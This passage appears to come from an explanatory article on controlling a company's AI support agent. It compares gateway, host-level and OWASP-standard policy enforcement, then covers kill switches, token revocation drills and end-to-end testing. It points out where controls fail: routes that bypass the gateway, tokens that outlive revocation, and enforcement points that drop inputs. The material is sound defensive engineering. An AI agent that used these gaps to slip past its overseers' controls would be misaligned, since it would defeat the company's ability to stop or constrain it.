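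Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, released in June, works inside the host. It applies rules at eight points between the agent's start and its shutdown, including before and after each tool call. A rule can allow an action, warn about it, deny it or escalate it to a person. A rule can also use the session's history, but the host has to supply that history, so a rule about an earlier lookup can't work if the host leaves the lookup out. Microsoft's example is a policy that stops an agent from emailing anyone outside the company. The support agent would need a modified version of this policy before it could answer a customer.

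OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is a separate project with the same initials. It defines where agent platforms should let outside policies intervene, so a company can use the same rules in different frameworks. Under a draft of version 0.1.0, every product must meet a core baseline, while cryptographic signatures and stronger audit chains are optional. A buyer would therefore have to ask which optional parts a product includes.

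| Approach | Where it checks | What it can enforce across platforms | What the company must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS and Google gateways | Between the agent and its tools | Which agents may use which tools | A block on routes that avoid the gateway |
| Microsoft's specification | Inside the host | Rules that depend on earlier steps and data labels | An accurate session history |
| OWASP's standard | At points built into agent platforms | The same rules in different frameworks | Platforms that support the standard |

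The support agent could use a gateway and host-level rules together, because they fail in different ways. The gateway still works if a developer forgets a check in the host, and the host has the history needed to enforce rules about whole chains. The suppliers describe what these products can do but give little indication of how many attacks they stop in practice.

Companies also need a way to switch an agent off. Microsoft says administrators can disable an agent in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, and that the agent can't add tools to itself unless somebody republishes it. But disabling an agent may not stop a thief who has copied one of its tokens.

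### Testing the whole chain

Before release, the company should run tickets from start to finish in a copy of its systems with invented customers. Testers can put a unique marker in each invented payment history, then search every outgoing email, issue and chat message for the markers. The tests should include ordinary tickets as well as attacks, to catch rules that block legitimate work.

Some tests should break the controls on purpose, for example by switching off the decision point halfway through a ticket. Testers need to check the log as well as the outcome. Shaw made enforcement points drop some of a tool's inputs in 217 test cases. In 97 of them the decision stayed the same, so only the recorded request revealed the fault.

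A company can run a new policy without enforcing it at first. According to AWS, AgentCore has a mode that only logs what a policy would have done, so the company can find a rule that would block every reply before it affects customers. Someone has to set a date for turning on enforcement, because the policy provides no protection until then.

The company should test again whenever a tool, its description, the model, a policy or a platform's permissions change. The gateway can compare each tool's description with the approved copy and suspend the tool if they differ. Retesting only the changed tool would miss new combinations. The support agent's five tools make 20 ordered pairs. A change to one tool affects eight of those pairs, and a sixth tool would add ten more, along with longer chains.

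Revocation needs regular drills that measure the time to revoke all access, from the order to stop until the last platform rejects the agent's credentials. If the gateway stops forwarding calls after two seconds but the code host accepts an existing token for another ten minutes, revocation takes about ten minutes. Testers should try a copy of each token from outside the gateway, as the thieves in the Drift case would have done. They should also check for refresh tokens, tokens obtained through exchange and replies still waiting to go out.

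Staff should handle tickets without the agent during the drill. If the support desk can't manage an afternoon that way, the incident manager may hesitate to use the kill switch during a real incident.
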